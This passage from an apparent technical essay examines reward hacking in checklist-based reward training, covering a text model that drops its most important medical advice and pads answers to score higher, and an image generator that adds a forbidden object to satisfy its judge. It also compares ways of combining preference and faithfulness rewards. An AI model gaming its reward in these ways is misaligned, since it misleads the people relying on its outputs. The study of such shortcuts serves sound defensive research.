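A model can therefore drop its most important advice, mention one more item and score more than six points higher. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it produced about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text. Length was more a symptom than the cause, because halving the limit on answer length raised appropriateness by only about a point. The same kind of training made creative writing more appropriate, so the problem doesn't affect every task.

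A rising total score can also hide declines in some of its parts. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that as a model's total score rose during training, its scores on some groups of criteria systematically fell. They reduced these declines by comparing outputs within each group of criteria before combining the results.

Image generators learn similar shortcuts. Ban and colleagues describe a prompt in which children's toys should appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After training on preferences and faithfulness questions, the generator also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. An extra object like this makes a requested item easier for the judge to recognise, even though it contradicts the prompt.

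*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes shortcuts harder to learn by randomly leaving out some criteria in each training step. It also measures how often the training judge passes a criterion that a stronger judge from another model family rejects. This measurement seems useful for any training on checklists, but it can't reveal a requirement missing from the list both judges use.

### How many judge calls a training step needs

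With six requirements and a group of eight images, a judge has to answer 48 questions for each prompt. A preference model or a whole-prompt question needs only eight evaluations. Real training steps are much larger. Ban and colleagues generate 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 images per step:

| Method | One prompt, eight images | 48 prompts, 24 images each |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score or whole-prompt question | 8 calls | 1,152 calls |
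| Six questions, one per call | 48 calls | 6,912 calls |
| Six questions in a single call | 8 calls | 1,152 calls |

Their prompts have about 18 faithfulness questions each, which comes to roughly 21,000 answers per step, or more than 3 million over 150 steps. The true number is somewhat lower because the judge skips questions about objects it has already found missing.

Putting all the questions in a single call removes most of the extra computation. *Rubric Dropout* does this for text, and *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) trains a judge that splits an editing instruction into requirements and scores them all in one pass. The judge still has to write longer answers, but it processes each image only once. Ban and colleagues generate the questions before training and store them, so this step happens only once. I think the extra computation is the weakest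 objection, at least for developers who already use a vision-language model as the judge.

### Combining checks with preferences

Preferences and checks catch different faults, so Ban and colleagues tested them together on two image generators. The preference reward came from their model of Arena votes. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained generator's images to the original's.

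| Reward | FLUX.2-dev | Ideogram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 50.7% | 26.6% |
| Faithfulness questions only | 36.6% | not reported |
| Both | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| Both, plus questions about unwanted additions | 64.2% | 55.3% |

Each reward did worse alone than in combination. The Ideogram runs also included a reward for legible text. More preference data helped too, raising the best FLUX.2-dev result from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 64.2% with about 5.6 million. These results come from single training runs and reflect overall judgments, so they don't show how many images met every requirement.

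The usual way to combine the two rewards is a weighted sum. Ban and colleagues first divide each score by its standard deviation, so that neither dominates, and then add the scores with equal weights. Suppose a generator meets each of $n$ requirements independently with probability $p$. One violation then lowers the faithfulness score by

$$\frac{1/n}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

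standard deviations. At 85% accuracy, that is 1.1 with six requirements and 0.66 with 18. An image with one violation therefore beats a correct one if it is just 1.2 standard deviations more attractive, and each violation becomes cheaper as the specification gets longer.

Ban and colleagues' veto on known exploits is stricter. It cancels any positive preference score when an output uses a known exploit, but gives no points for avoiding one. With the Arena preference model, the veto won 63.5% of comparisons, while adding the exploit checks' verdicts to the reward won 52.6%. With PickScore, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. Unlike the veto, adding the verdicts gives the generator another score to exploit.

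Extending the veto to the prompt's own requirements wouldn't fully prevent compensation. A correct but ugly image could have a preference score of −1.5, while the veto would set an attractive faulty image's score to zero. The violation would lower the faulty image's total by only 1.1, so it would still score 0.4 higher than the correct one.

A threshold on every requirement closes this gap. If $a(x)$ rates an image's looks from 0 to 1, the reward could be

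$$R(x) = \begin{cases} \text{share of requirements met} & \text{if any requirement fails} \\ 1 + a(x) & \text{if all requirements pass} \end{cases}$$

With six requirements, a faulty image gets at most 0.83 and a correct one at least 1, so if the judge is right, looks can't make up for a violation. Partial credit still gives the generator something to learn from when no image is fully correct. In best-of-n selection, the same rule means discarding images that fail a check and choosing the best-looking of the rest.

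In training, though, better looks in some images can still make up for errors in others, because the generator maximises its average reward. Suppose one generator is fully correct 90% of the time with a looks score of 0.2, and another is correct 70% of the time with a looks score of 0.8. If every faulty image meets five of the six requirements, the first averages a reward of 1.16 and the second 1.51, so training would favour the less accurate generator. A smaller bonus for looks would reduce this problem.

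A constraint addresses it directly by requiring a minimum share $\tau$ of fully correct images:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}[a(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[S(x)] \ge \tau$$

$S(x)$ is 1 for a fully correct image and 0 otherwise. In practice, a developer would add $\lambda S(x)$ to the looks score and raise $\lambda$ whenever the share of correct images fell below the target. If the target were 90%, the second generator would no longer qualify, however attractive its images. A 90% target still allows one image in ten to be wrong, so a developer who needs every delivered image to be correct would also have to apply the threshold when selecting outputs.

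Published experiments support adding human preferences to separate checks. For known exploits, they also support letting a check veto an output instead of simply adding its score to the others. None appears to have compared a weighted sum, a threshold and a constraint using the same generator, judge and preference model.
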